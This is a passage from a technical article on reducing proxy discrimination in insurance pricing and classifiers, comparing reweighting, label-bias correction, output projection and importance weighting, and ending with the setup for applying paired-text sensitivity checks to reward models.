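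| Choice of shares | Share of women | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind score | 85% or 30% | 0.229 | 0.176 | 112.0 |
| Everyone scored as a man | 0% | 0.167 | 0.159 | 95.1 |
| Actual shares in the portfolio | 44.8% | 0.200 | 0.184 | 110.8 |
| Shares that preserve the total | 48.3% | 0.202 | 0.186 | 112.0 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.204 | 0.187 | 112.6 |
| Shares with the smallest squared error | 52.2% | 0.205 | 0.188 | 113.4 |
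| Everyone scored as a woman | 100% | 0.241 | 0.214 | 130.1 |

All the fixed shares bring the two rates much closer together than the blind score does. The difference between smokers and non-smokers is 0.053 under the blind score and about 0.017 under any of the four mixed choices. The choice among those four hardly matters in this portfolio, but scoring everyone as a man or everyone as a woman changes the total by about 15%.

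This paper also uses minimum relative entropy, but to choose the group shares. When there are more than two groups, many sets of shares preserve the total, and Lindholm and colleagues choose the set with the smallest KL divergence from the actual shares. The solution is a tilt, with P*(d) proportional to P(d) exp(βζ(d)), where ζ(d) is the average score the whole portfolio would have if everyone belonged to group d. Unlike with Miao and Pesenti's tilt, the insurer solves for β once for the whole portfolio, so the shares cannot vary with x.

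The formula also differs from a tilt when a group is missing from the data. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, education is a permitted feature and "girls college degree" is one of its values. No man has one, so the data contain no claim rate for men with that value. A tilt fails there because it can only reweight people who exist. The discrimination-free price can still be calculated if the insurer assumes, for example, that men differ from women by the same percentage at every level of education, though no data could test that assumption. The insurer could also set the reference share of women to 100%, so that the missing claim rate isn't needed. If "boys college degree" were another value, no reference share would avoid both gaps, and an insurer unwilling to make such an assumption would have to drop the feature.

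### Tests on learned models

The averaging formula, unlike the tilt, has been tested on learned models. Lindholm and colleagues simulated 100,000 health insurance policies in which only women between 20 and 40 had birth-related costs and 80% of smokers were women. They trained neural networks with and without gender as an input. Without gender, the network predicted higher birth-related costs for smokers, although smoking did not affect those costs in the simulation. The networks given gender learned the true pattern, and averaging their output over the actual gender shares gave prices close to the correct ones. The average price was 0.2050, compared with a predicted average cost of 0.2054, and raising the share of women used in the averaging from 45.05% to 45.64% removed the difference.

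Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, applied the same averaging to classifiers. They asked whether a model trained on discriminatory decisions can predict what fair decisions would have been. Their method fits the aware model and then picks the shares that minimise the prediction error on the training data. They prove that it recovers the fair decisions, up to a constant, if discrimination only added an amount that depended on the group.

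Their clearest experiment used photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the outcome and gender as the protected attribute. They relabelled half the blond men in the training data as not blond, to imitate a biased decision-maker. An image has no separate input for gender, so they drew coloured boxes on the photographs, green for women and blue for men, and trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on these images. To score a new photograph, they ran it through the classifier once with each colour and averaged the two outputs. The errors and group disparities were close to those of a model trained on the correct labels. A model trained on the biased labels without the boxes did much worse, especially on blond men, apparently because it inferred gender from the face and hair.

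Results on real decisions were less striking. The averaged model performed about as well as a model that left out the protected attribute, both on COMPAS, a set of 7,214 criminal records from Florida, and on a German credit dataset with 1,000 people. Nobody knows the fair outcomes in these datasets, so the comparison relied on accuracy and group disparities, neither of which measures proxy inference directly.

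### The meaning of zero

The half-and-half shares in the fictitious portfolio come from coding D as −1 and +1. Other codes give different scores because sensitivity is defined by multiplying D by 1+ε. This leaves D = 0 unchanged, so a group coded 0 contributes nothing to the sensitivity, however high its risk.

If h is a straight line in d, the dependence on codes has a simple form:

d · ∂_d h(x,d) = h(x,d) − h(x,0)

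The average of the left-hand side is zero exactly when the average of h(x,D) equals h(x,0). So in a linear model, a score with zero sensitivity is the aware model's prediction for someone whose code is 0. With codes −1 and +1, no one has code 0, and the score is halfway between the model's predictions for the two groups.

Suppose the codes are 0 for the group that was −1 and 1 for the other. The aware model becomes 0.4 + 0.1x + 0.2d, which makes the same predictions as before for every person. With these codes, a tilt approaches zero sensitivity only as the weight of group 1 vanishes. In the limit everyone gets the score of group 0, which is 0.50 in postcode +1 and 0.30 in postcode −1. Reversing the code gives everyone the score of the other group, 0.70 and 0.50. The three codings thus give three different answers from the same predictions:

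| Coding | Postcode +1 | Postcode −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Group −1 recoded as 0, group +1 as 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Group +1 recoded as 0, group −1 as 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The actual claim rate is 0.50, so both 0/1 codings also get the total wrong by a fifth. They also require much more extreme weights. To score everyone in postcode +1 as a member of group −1, the 20% who are in that group must each have a weight of 5 and the other 80% a weight of zero, which gives a KL divergence of 1.61.

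With three or more groups, the order of the codes matters too. Miao and Pesenti code marital status as −1 for married, 0 for single and +1 for other, and each step up adds 3 to the expected loss. Without the mean constraint, if an expected-claim price had zero sensitivity to marital status, everyone would pay the price for single people. If the codes were 0, 1 and 2 and the intercept were 3 lower, the loss model would be identical, but everyone would pay the price for married people. Miao and Pesenti say that people often choose such values arbitrarily, and give this as a reason for smoothing them. Smoothing spreads each code out slightly but leaves zero in the same place.

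Standard data preparation tends to produce encodings that don't suit the method. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (2022) identifies one-hot and target encoding as the two most widely used ways to turn categories into numbers, and notes that earlier work on fair machine learning used encodings without discussing the choice. One-hot encoding gives each group its own 0/1 column. In a linear model where every column has a nonzero coefficient, zero sensitivity to a column means its group has no weight, so zero sensitivity to all the columns would leave no group with any weight. If the analyst omits one column, as is usual in regression, everyone is scored as a member of the omitted group.

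Target encoding replaces each group with its average outcome. In the fictitious portfolio, the codes would be 0.66 and 0.34. Because both codes and the slope are positive, Φ is positive for everyone, and no weighting can bring its average to zero, even in the limit. Age in years causes the same problem in a model where risk rises steadily with age.

Subtracting the portfolio average from the codes solves this. The code 0 then stands for the portfolio average, and in a linear model the insensitive score equals the discrimination-free price calculated with the actual group shares. In Miao and Pesenti's example with 60% men, the centred codes would be −1.2 for women and 0.8 for men. Zero sensitivity would then give men a share of 1.2/2, or 60%.

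### Slopes between categories

A derivative with respect to d depends on the model's output between the two group codes, where there are no people. Two models can therefore make the same prediction for everyone in the data and still have different derivatives. Adding 0.02(d² − 1) to the aware model of the fictitious portfolio changes no prediction, because the extra term is zero for both groups. But it changes the slope from 0.1 to 0.14 at d = +1 and to 0.06 at d = −1. The tilted share of group +1 then falls to 30% in both postcodes, and the scores fall from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.56 and 0.36. A neural network trained on two values of d can easily contain a curve of this kind, and its accuracy would not reveal it.

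Decision trees have the opposite problem. A tree, or a boosted combination of trees, splits at some value between the codes and is flat on either side, so its derivative at each code is zero. A program that applied the procedure literally would find no sensitivity, give every group a weight of 1 and return the blind score.

Miao and Pesenti's treatment of categories doesn't resolve this. They extend h to values between the codes with a step function that jumps at the codes, and they replace each code with a narrow bell curve centered on it. Half of each bell curve lies above the code, where the step function gives the prediction for the next category. So the smoothed model assigns the wrong prediction to about half of the people in every category except the highest, however narrow the curve. Moving the jumps to the midpoints between codes would correct the predictions, but the slope at the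 codes would then be zero, as in a tree.

The difference h(x,1) − h(x,0), with the groups coded 0 and 1, is a good measure of direct dependence on D and needs no derivatives, but reweighting can't change it. In postcode +1 it is 0.20 for every resident, regardless of their own group, so its average is 0.20 under any weights. When Φ has no variance, the tilt exp(−ηΦ)/Z equals 1 for every η.

Drawing a straight line between the two predictions and keeping the factor d does work. With codes −1 and +1, the slope at both ends is half the difference between the groups' predictions. Φ is therefore equal and opposite for the two groups, and the shares are always half and half, whatever type of model produced the predictions. The calculation doesn't require a derivative, a value of η or a model of P(d|x).

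### Probabilities and logits

The straight line has to be straight on some scale. Many classifiers add up the effects of their inputs on the logit scale, where the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), and then convert the total into a probability. Take a logistic model with

logit h(x,d) = x + d

and codes −1 and +1 for both variables. The derivative of the probability with respect to d is h(1−h), which is largest when h is 0.5 and shrinks as h approaches 0 or 1.

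In postcode +1, the probability is 0.881 for group +1 and 0.50 for group −1. The slopes are 0.105 and 0.25 respectively, so Φ is 0.105 and −0.25. For Φ to average zero, group +1's share must be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.105), or 70.4%. In postcode −1 the slopes are swapped, so group +1's share is 29.6%.

| Score | Postcode +1 | Postcode −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind score, with 80% of each postcode in one group | 0.805 | 0.195 |
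| Zero sensitivity of the probability | 0.768 | 0.232 |
| Zero sensitivity of the logit, converted to a probability | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Average probability with equal shares | 0.690 | 0.310 |

The 70.4% and 29.6% come entirely from the shape of the logistic curve and would be the same if each postcode had equal numbers from both groups. In that case X and D would be independent, the blind scores would be 0.690 and 0.310, and there would be no proxy inference to remove. But the procedure would still raise the score in postcode +1 to 0.768 and lower it in postcode −1 to 0.232. A blind model would produce these scores if postcode +1 had more people from group +1, so a procedure meant to remove the influence of D would have created the pattern of proxy inference.

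When the postcodes really are 80% one group, imposing zero sensitivity moves the score only a little way in the right direction. Measured against equal shares, proxy inference accounts for 0.114 of the blind score in postcode +1, and about two thirds of that remains in the zero-sensitivity score of 0.768.

On the logit scale, the slope is 1 for everyone, so the shares stay equal in both postcodes. Averaging the logits with these shares gives a logit of x, or probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Averaging the probabilities with the same shares gives 0.690 and 0.310, the discrimination-free price. Both methods remove proxy inference because the shares don't vary with x, but their results differ by 0.04.

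With three groups, P(d|x) can also affect the score. If we add a middle group with code 0 to the logistic model, that group's probability in postcode +1 is 0.731 and its Φ is zero. The constraint fixes the ratio between the two outer groups, whose average is still 0.768, but not the middle group's share, which the tilt takes partly from P(d|x). The score therefore lies between 0.731 and 0.768, and is lower where more people belong to the middle group. This is again proxy inference, even though the sensitivity is zero. Minimising KL divergence affects the score here, unlike in the two-group case, because it brings in information about who lives where.

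### Choosing the codes, the scale and the shares

Setting one group to 0 makes that group the standard for everyone. This is easy to explain, and if the group is large, its claim rates are also the best estimated. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose a similar algorithm for pretrial detention decisions, which they call "minorities-as-whites". They tested it and a "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm on data from New York City, and both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms. The choice of standard needs a reason, such as a belief that one group's records are free of past discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues regard a single reference value as arbitrary and point out that with more than two groups it is unclear which value to use. Using a single value can also shift the average score a long way,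 as the 0/1 codings did.

Codes of −1 and +1 treat two groups symmetrically whatever their sizes, but they don't extend naturally to three groups, because one group would have to go in the middle. Centred codes work for any number of groups and for age. In a linear model, they also keep the average score correct if the reweighting uses the actual group shares. However, their zero point is the population mean, so it shifts when the population's makeup changes.

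The argument for using the probability scale is that prices and expected numbers of defaults are sums of probabilities. But a logistic model is additive on the logit scale, so removing the sensitivity there removes the term for D and nothing else. If a classifier is additive on the logit scale, I think the distortion caused by taking the derivative on the probability scale is a decisive reason not to do so. Averaging probabilities over fixed shares avoids this distortion and still gives a score in the units needed for decisions.

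There is a causal argument for using the population's actual shares as the reference shares. Lindholm and colleagues consider a situation where D may affect both X and Y, X affects Y, and no unmeasured factor affects more than one of them. Averaging over the actual shares then gives the expected outcome if someone set X to x by intervention, without changing D. In the fictitious portfolio, moving randomly chosen people into postcode +1 would give them a claim rate of 0.60. The formula removes proxy inference even if these assumptions fail, but the causal interpretation depends on them. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) also uses the actual shares, under the name "marginal interventional mixture".

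Shares that preserve the total suit an insurer or lender that has to cover its costs, and Lindholm and colleagues' tilt gives the set of such shares closest to the actual ones. If the effects of X and D on the outcome add up, the actual shares already preserve the total and no correction is necessary. The drawback of choosing the shares for accuracy, as Grabowicz and colleagues do, is that the association between X and D influences them, even though they are still the same for every x. The blind score is the most accurate score that uses only x, so minimising the error moves the shares towards those that best reproduce it. In the smoking example, this raises the share of women from its actual 44.8% to 52.2%, because most smokers are women.

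Equal shares don't depend on the population, so scores stay stable when its composition changes. But they give a very small group as much influence as a large one, which makes the score depend heavily on the aware model's estimates for a few people. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) allows any "socially justified prior" instead of the actual shares, which leaves the choice to whoever has to justify it. For a protected attribute with a few categories, stating the shares openly and averaging over them is easier to defend than letting them be determined by codes and slopes that few people would think to check.

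## Reweighting the training data or projecting the fitted classifier

The prediction-time procedure still requires an aware model. An organisation that would rather run a single model that never receives D can weight the training data before fitting the model or adjust its outputs afterwards.

Reweighting the data does not change the scores of a classifier that has already been fitted. Under the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 from the fictitious portfolio, half of each group lives in each postcode, so the blind score averages 0.50 in both groups and the weighted gap is zero. But residents of postcode +1 still have a score of 0.66, and the unweighted gap is still 0.192.

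Refitting the blind model to the weighted data changes the scores to 0.60 and 0.40, the same as the prediction-time route. If the weights must also satisfy the mean constraint, the refitted model is identical to the original.

Most published methods are designed to close the group gap rather than limit the fitted model's sensitivity to D. A sensitivity constraint would not change a blind model, which has no slope in D because D is not one of its inputs.

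### Weights that make group and outcome independent

The best-known training weights come from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. Each record gets a weight that depends on its group and its outcome:

w(d,y) = P(d) P(y) / P(d,y)

The numerator is the share that the combination would have if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is its actual share.

| Group D | Claim | Actual share | Share if independent | Weight |
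|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.758 |
| +1 | No | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.471 |
| −1 | Yes | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.471 |
| −1 | No | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.758 |

These weights also solve a minimum-relative-entropy problem. Of all distributions with the four shares in the fourth column, the reweighted one is closest to the original, because the weights don't change the mix of postcodes within each combination. The KL divergence is 0.054 and the effective sample size is 90% of the actual size, so these weights change the data much less than the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 do.

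The formula requires categorical outcomes and attributes. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) extends it to continuous ones, such as age or income, by estimating densities instead of shares.

A blind model refitted with these weights gives a score of 0.571 in postcode +1 and 0.429 in postcode −1. The gap among real people falls from 0.192 to 0.086.

### Why a gap remains

In the weighted data both groups have a claim rate of exactly 0.50. The refitted model, however, sees only postcodes, and the weights barely change who lives where: group +1 makes up 78% of the weighted residents of postcode +1, compared with 80% before. The weighted claim rates are:

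| Postcode X | Group +1 | Group −1 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.546 | 0.660 | 0.571 |
| −1 | 0.340 | 0.454 | 0.429 |

Within each group, people in postcode +1 still claim more often. A blind model learns this and gives postcode +1 the higher score, and most of group +1 lives there. If postcode is the only permitted feature, the gap closes completely only when everyone gets the same score.

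The table also shows that, within the same postcode, group +1 claims more often than group −1 in reality but less often in the weighted data. The weights have to reverse this order to equalise the overall rates, because group +1 is concentrated in the postcode with more claims. The refitted score in postcode +1 therefore falls below 0.60, the score without any proxy inference. This means the weights have removed some of the postcode's own effect as well as all the proxy inference, which is more than someone who objects only to proxy inference would want. A gap still remains, so the weights would not satisfy someone who objects to the gap either.

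The weights come much closer to closing the gap when the model takes D as an input. An aware model refitted to the same weighted data has a gap of 0.009 among real people, compared with 0.32 originally.

### Treating the recorded labels as biased

Kamiran and Calders fix their weights before training. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, adjust the weights until the fitted model has no gap, and justify this with a theory of how the data became biased.

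They assume that true, unbiased labels exist and that someone overwrote them while trying to be accurate. Of all the label functions with a given amount of bias, the recorded one is then the closest to the truth in KL divergence. The Lagrangian argument for the tilt gives the relation between the two:

y_true(y|x) ∝ y_recorded(y|x) · exp(Σ_k λ_k c_k(x,y))

Each c_k expresses a fairness requirement for one group, and λ_k is its multiplier. For equal rates of positive predictions, c_k(x,0) is 0 and c_k(x,1) is g(x)/Z − 1, where g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 otherwise, and Z is the group's share of the population. The average of c_k under a model's predictions is zero when the group receives positive predictions at the same rate as the whole population.

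The exponential factors, rescaled to add up to 1 over the possible labels, serve as training weights. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the recorded labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, although with a somewhat different distribution of x. Nobody knows the multipliers in advance, so an algorithm searches for them:

1. Train the classifier without weights.
2. Measure how far each group's rate of positive predictions is from the overall rate.
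3. Lower a group's multiplier if its rate is too high, and raise it if the rate is too low.
4. Recompute the weights, retrain the classifier and return to step 2.

They tested the algorithm with logistic regression on five standard datasets. The table gives their results for models that were not given the protected attribute. The violation measures how far the groups' rates of positive predictions are from equal.

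| Dataset | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted | Violation, unweighted | Violation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4% | 9.9% | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| COMPAS | 31.2% | 42.6% | 0.136 | 0.026 |
| Communities and crime | 14.8% | 30.3% | 0.396 | 0.007 |
| German credit | 24.9% | 25.2% | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Adult income | 14.2% | 17.4% | 0.111 | 0.033 |

The violation fell on every dataset, with little loss of accuracy on bank marketing and German credit. The result on communities and crime is much less impressive than it looks, because the weighted classifier did no better than a rule that calls every community low-crime. The task was to predict whether a community's crime rate was above the 70th percentile, so that rule would be wrong about 30% of the time and have no violation.

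In the fictitious portfolio, the algorithm would likewise keep adjusting its multipliers until a blind model scored both postcodes at 0.50. By then, a claim from group +1 would carry less than a third of the weight of a non-claim, and the reverse would hold in group −1.

### If the labels are not biased in that way

The final weights can't be relied on to recover the true labels, contrary to the theory, because the true claim rates they imply depend on which inputs the analyst gives the model. For members of group −1 in postcode +1, whose recorded claim rate is 0.50, the weights imply a true rate of 0.77 if the model doesn't use D and 0.66 if it does. The algorithm stops when the model's predictions meet the constraint, whether or not the weights have corrected the labels. A model without D needs more extreme weights to meet the constraint, so the algorithm stops much later.

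The assumption also requires the true labels to satisfy the fairness constraint. If insurance claims are recorded correctly and the groups claim at different rates, there is no bias to undo, and the weights introduce an error.

Even if the labels are biased, the bias may not have the form that Jiang and Nachum assume. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes two ways in which data about a disadvantaged group can become distorted. In the first, some of the group's positive cases never enter the dataset. If each is retained with probability β, the odds of a positive label are multiplied by β for every x, which matches Jiang and Nachum's assumption. In the second, a labeller marks some positive cases as negative, which multiplies the probability instead of the odds. Suppose two applicants have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the labeller marks half of all positive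 cases as negative, so that the recorded probabilities are 0.45 and 0.10. To recover the true probabilities, the first applicant's odds must be multiplied by 11 and the second's by 2.25, so no single multiplier for the group can correct both.

Blum and Stangl prove that a different constraint, equal true positive rates, recovers the best classifier under both distortions. Their proof assumes that the groups have equal base rates and equally noisy labels. It also limits the amount of noise and the size of the disadvantaged group. Requiring equal rates of positive predictions does not work under such broad conditions.

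Jiang and Nachum's own test with artificial bias went well. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset to "2" and gave the algorithm the correct proportion of 2s, which was 10%. The resulting classifier was 96.2% accurate on the true labels, compared with 88.2% without correction and 97.9% when trained on the true labels. This test also departs from their assumption, because a tilt multiplies odds and so could never turn an obvious 7 into a 2. However, digits are rarely ambiguous and most 7s kept their label, whereas decisions about loans or job applicants are seldom so clear-cut.

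### Projecting the outputs

Jiang and Nachum's algorithm retrains the classifier in every round. Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, leave the classifier as it is and modify its outputs. They look for the probabilities h(c|x) over classes c that are closest to the original ones, averaged over the population, subject to a set of group-fairness constraints. This is called information projection. With KL divergence as the measure of closeness, the solution is a tilt of the classifier's outputs:

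h(c|x) = h_base(c|x) · exp(−Σ_k λ_k G_k(x,c)) / Z(x)

G_k(x,c) measures how much raising the probability of class c for someone with features x would contribute to breaking constraint k. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theory also covers other divergences, and the paper describes Jiang and Nachum's method as the special case of two classes and KL divergence.

When the constraint is equal rates of positive predictions across groups, G is P(D=a|x)/P(D=a) − 1, leaving aside a tolerance term. If D is one of the model's inputs, P(D=a|x) is 1 or 0. Otherwise, Alghamdi and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate it. The projected model then adjusts everyone's score using that estimate, even though it never receives D itself.

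In the fictitious portfolio, G for group +1 is 0.6 in postcode +1 and −0.6 in postcode −1. If each group's average score has to be within 10% of the overall average of 0.50, the projection lowers the log-odds by 0.33 in postcode +1 and raises them by 0.33 in postcode −1. The postcode scores become 0.583 and 0.417, and the gap between the group averages becomes 0.10. If the group averages had to equal the overall average exactly, both postcodes would score 0.50.

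With more features, the adjustment depends most on those that best predict D, even if they are unrelated to the outcome. In the earlier insurance example with two independent features, it would depend mainly on X₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with D but is unrelated to claims. This correction also guesses at group membership, so a person who dislikes proxy inference for that reason has the same reason to dislike the correction.

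Alghamdi and colleagues compared their algorithm with existing methods on Adult, COMPAS and a study of American high-school students. They also ran it on data from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with more than a million records and several outcome classes. They report competitive trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and fast running times on the Brazilian data. For two-class problems, the strongest competing method was the reductions approach, which retrains a classifier repeatedly under fairness constraints. Projection's advantages are mainly practical, since it needs no retraining and handles more than two classes.

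### Recent tests of reweighting

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated data so that they would know the correct answers. They generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six conditions. The outcome rate was always 10% in group B and about 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A, which made up 20% or 50% of the population. They trained six types of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights. All the classifiers had group membership as an input.

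With logistic regression, reweighting roughly halved the difference in positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when group A was a minority with the higher rate. The paper doesn't explain why it stopped at half, but its own formula for the effect of the weights does. In a well-specified logistic regression, the weights shift the log-odds of everyone in group g by

logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1 | G=g)

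The shifts therefore differ between the groups by logit 0.135 − logit 0.10 = 0.34. The simulation gave members of group A an advantage of 0.7 in log-odds over otherwise identical members of group B. Because the other features spread people's risks widely, the groups' overall rates differ less in log-odds than similar individuals from different groups do. The weights remove only the difference in overall rates, which is 49% of the difference between similar individuals. When group A had the lower rate, the same calculation predicts a reduction of 56%, and the simulated difference fell by 55%, from 3.8 to 1.7 points.

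Part of the improvement came from missing more real cases in the group with the higher rate. When that group was a minority, the share of its real cases that logistic regression missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This accounted for about three quarters of the apparent progress towards equal miss rates. When the group was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2.0 points, because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate and the smaller group therefore gets the larger shift. Across the six classifiers, the miss rate for a high-rate minority rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Checking only accuracy and the gap between groups would not have revealed this increase.

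The simulated features were independent of group, so there were no proxies. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may differ when a model isn't given the group as an input and correlated features act as proxies for it.

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, used 366,825 American episodes of opioid addiction treatment to predict who would leave early. Black patients made up 16% of the sample and left early in 60% of episodes, compared with 53% for White patients. The models' false alarm rates for the two groups differed by 25 to 30 points, far more than this 7-point gap. By the formula above, Kamiran and Calders's weights would lower Black patients' log-odds of leaving early by 0.25 and raise White patients' by 0.05, so the smaller group would receive most of the adjustment. When Wang and colleagues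 tested these weights and two other corrections, the corrections narrowed particular gaps but often raised errors for other groups or reduced overall performance.

Fixed weights also did poorly in a comparison on real data. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on 11 datasets with equal weights, Kamiran and Calders's weights, and weights found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on the range of trade-offs it offered between accuracy and fairness. Kamiran and Calders's weights were not distinguishable from equal weights. When fairness meant equal rates of positive predictions, their estimated advantage was 0.045, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.136. With accuracy and this kind of fairness as the two goals, the evolved weights significantly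 outperformed both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets.

The comparison is biased towards the evolved weights, however. The genetic algorithm tried 1,000 different weightings in each run, while the other methods trained 1,000 forests that differed only in their random seed. A measure that gives higher scores to a wider range of trade-offs will favour a method that tries many settings. The final selection also used the test data, which makes the best of many attempts look better than it is.

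Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, compared several methods on seven datasets. One method weighted each example in inverse proportion to the share of the data with the same group and label. These weights resemble Kamiran and Calders's but also make the two labels equally common. With a small neural network, they narrowed the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions on three datasets and widened it on four. Accuracy fell on six, by as much as 14 points, probably in large part because the labels were forced to be equally common. Removing the protected attribute from the inputs barely changed the difference between groups on most of the datasets. On Adult, it went from 0.193 to 0.190. In the same comparison, Jiang and Nachum's algorithm lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 0.789 to 0.558 on a dataset of medical spending.

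### Networks that fit all their training data

Weights matter when a model can't fit every training example, because they determine which errors add most to the training loss. A model whose only input is a postcode flag can't fit everyone, since people in the same postcode have different outcomes. A large neural network with detailed inputs often can fit every training example, and then there is no trade-off between errors for the weights to influence.

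The usual training loss makes the effect easy to see. Let m be the margin, meaning how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. For large m, the logistic loss of an example with weight w is approximately

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. If the network fits all the data, training keeps increasing the margins without limit, so an offset of 5.5 matters less and less. In linear models, the boundary converges to the one with the largest minimum margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

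Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found something similar in realistic networks. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while networks with identical class weights but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is based on majority votes over nine networks, which smooth out random variation. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change the result, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

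L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved part of the effect of reweighting by stopping the margins from growing indefinitely. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also helped, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. If an analyst relies on L2 regularisation, the strength of the fairness correction depends on a setting chosen for other reasons.

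Later theory supports these findings. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain them by which solution gradient descent reaches when several fit the data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the negative result to weights that change during training, and *Contextures* (2025) restates it for models with more parameters than examples. Updating the weights, as Jiang and Nachum do, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem in such a network. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weights' effect fades as training continues.

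*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) avoids the problem by changing the loss so that it falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/m^α, instead of exponentially. A weight w then rescales the margin by a factor of w^(1/α), however large the margins grow. Another option is to retrain only the last layer, which can leave too few adjustable parameters to fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose weights in that setting.

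Another option is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but did not begin to tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, distinctions involving more examples are learned sooner, and weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency make the learning times roughly equal. Training with or without weights ends at the same solution, so the benefit of weighting depends on when training stops.

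Early stopping is not much of a restriction for language models. Byrd and Lipton note that developers typically fine-tune BERT, an early language model, for three or four passes through the data, whereas in their experiment the predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights would probably still have an effect after a run of ordinary length, but the size of the effect would depend on the number of passes.

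Discarding examples worked better than weighting them in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, because it changes which points the network has to fit. But discarding uses data less efficiently. To reproduce Kamiran and Calders's weights in the fictitious portfolio, an analyst would keep every record with weight 1.471 and a random 52% of the others. This would discard 32% of the data, while weighting reduces the effective sample size by only 10%.

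Projection avoids the problem because it changes the outputs after training. But the multipliers should come from data the network has not seen. A network that has fitted every training example gives those examples probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a tilt calibrated on those probabilities would be far too strong or too weak for the less certain scores of new cases.

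## Applying the method to a reward model

A reward model r(c,a) gives a number to an answer a written in response to a prompt c. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of picking a₁ over a₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = σ(r(c,a₁) − r(c,a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

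Equal rewards mean a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 means 73%. The training loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice:

−log σ(r(c, chosen) − r(c, rejected))

This loss depends only on the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would leave it unchanged.

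Developers then use the reward model to train a language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely. They can also have a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward.

### Paired texts in place of a derivative

The aware model h(x,d) had a separate input for the protected attribute D, but a reward model receives only text. D may be an attribute of the user, for example one who mentions being a woman, or of a person described in the answer. The only sign of D may also be a dialect or a name. Nothing in the input can be multiplied by 1+ε, so the derivative used in the pricing theorem does not exist.

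A finite difference can take its place. If the cue is in the answer, the paired difference is

S = r(c,a_A) − r(c,a_B)

where a_A and a_B are versions of the same answer that differ only in the attribute. To adapt the fictitious portfolio, let x record whether an answer cites a source, let d record which of two dialects it uses, and let the reward follow the old formula, 0.5 + 0.1x + 0.1d. The paired difference is then 0.20 with or without a source. People choosing between the two versions would pick the favoured dialect σ(0.20) = 55% of the time.

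A cue in the prompt needs more care. The two rewards now belong to different prompts, and training leaves the offset between prompts undetermined. A second answer removes the offset:

[r(c_A,a₁) − r(c_A,a₂)] − [r(c_B,a₁) − r(c_B,a₂)]

This is zero if changing the group named in the prompt doesn't change how much better one answer is than the other.

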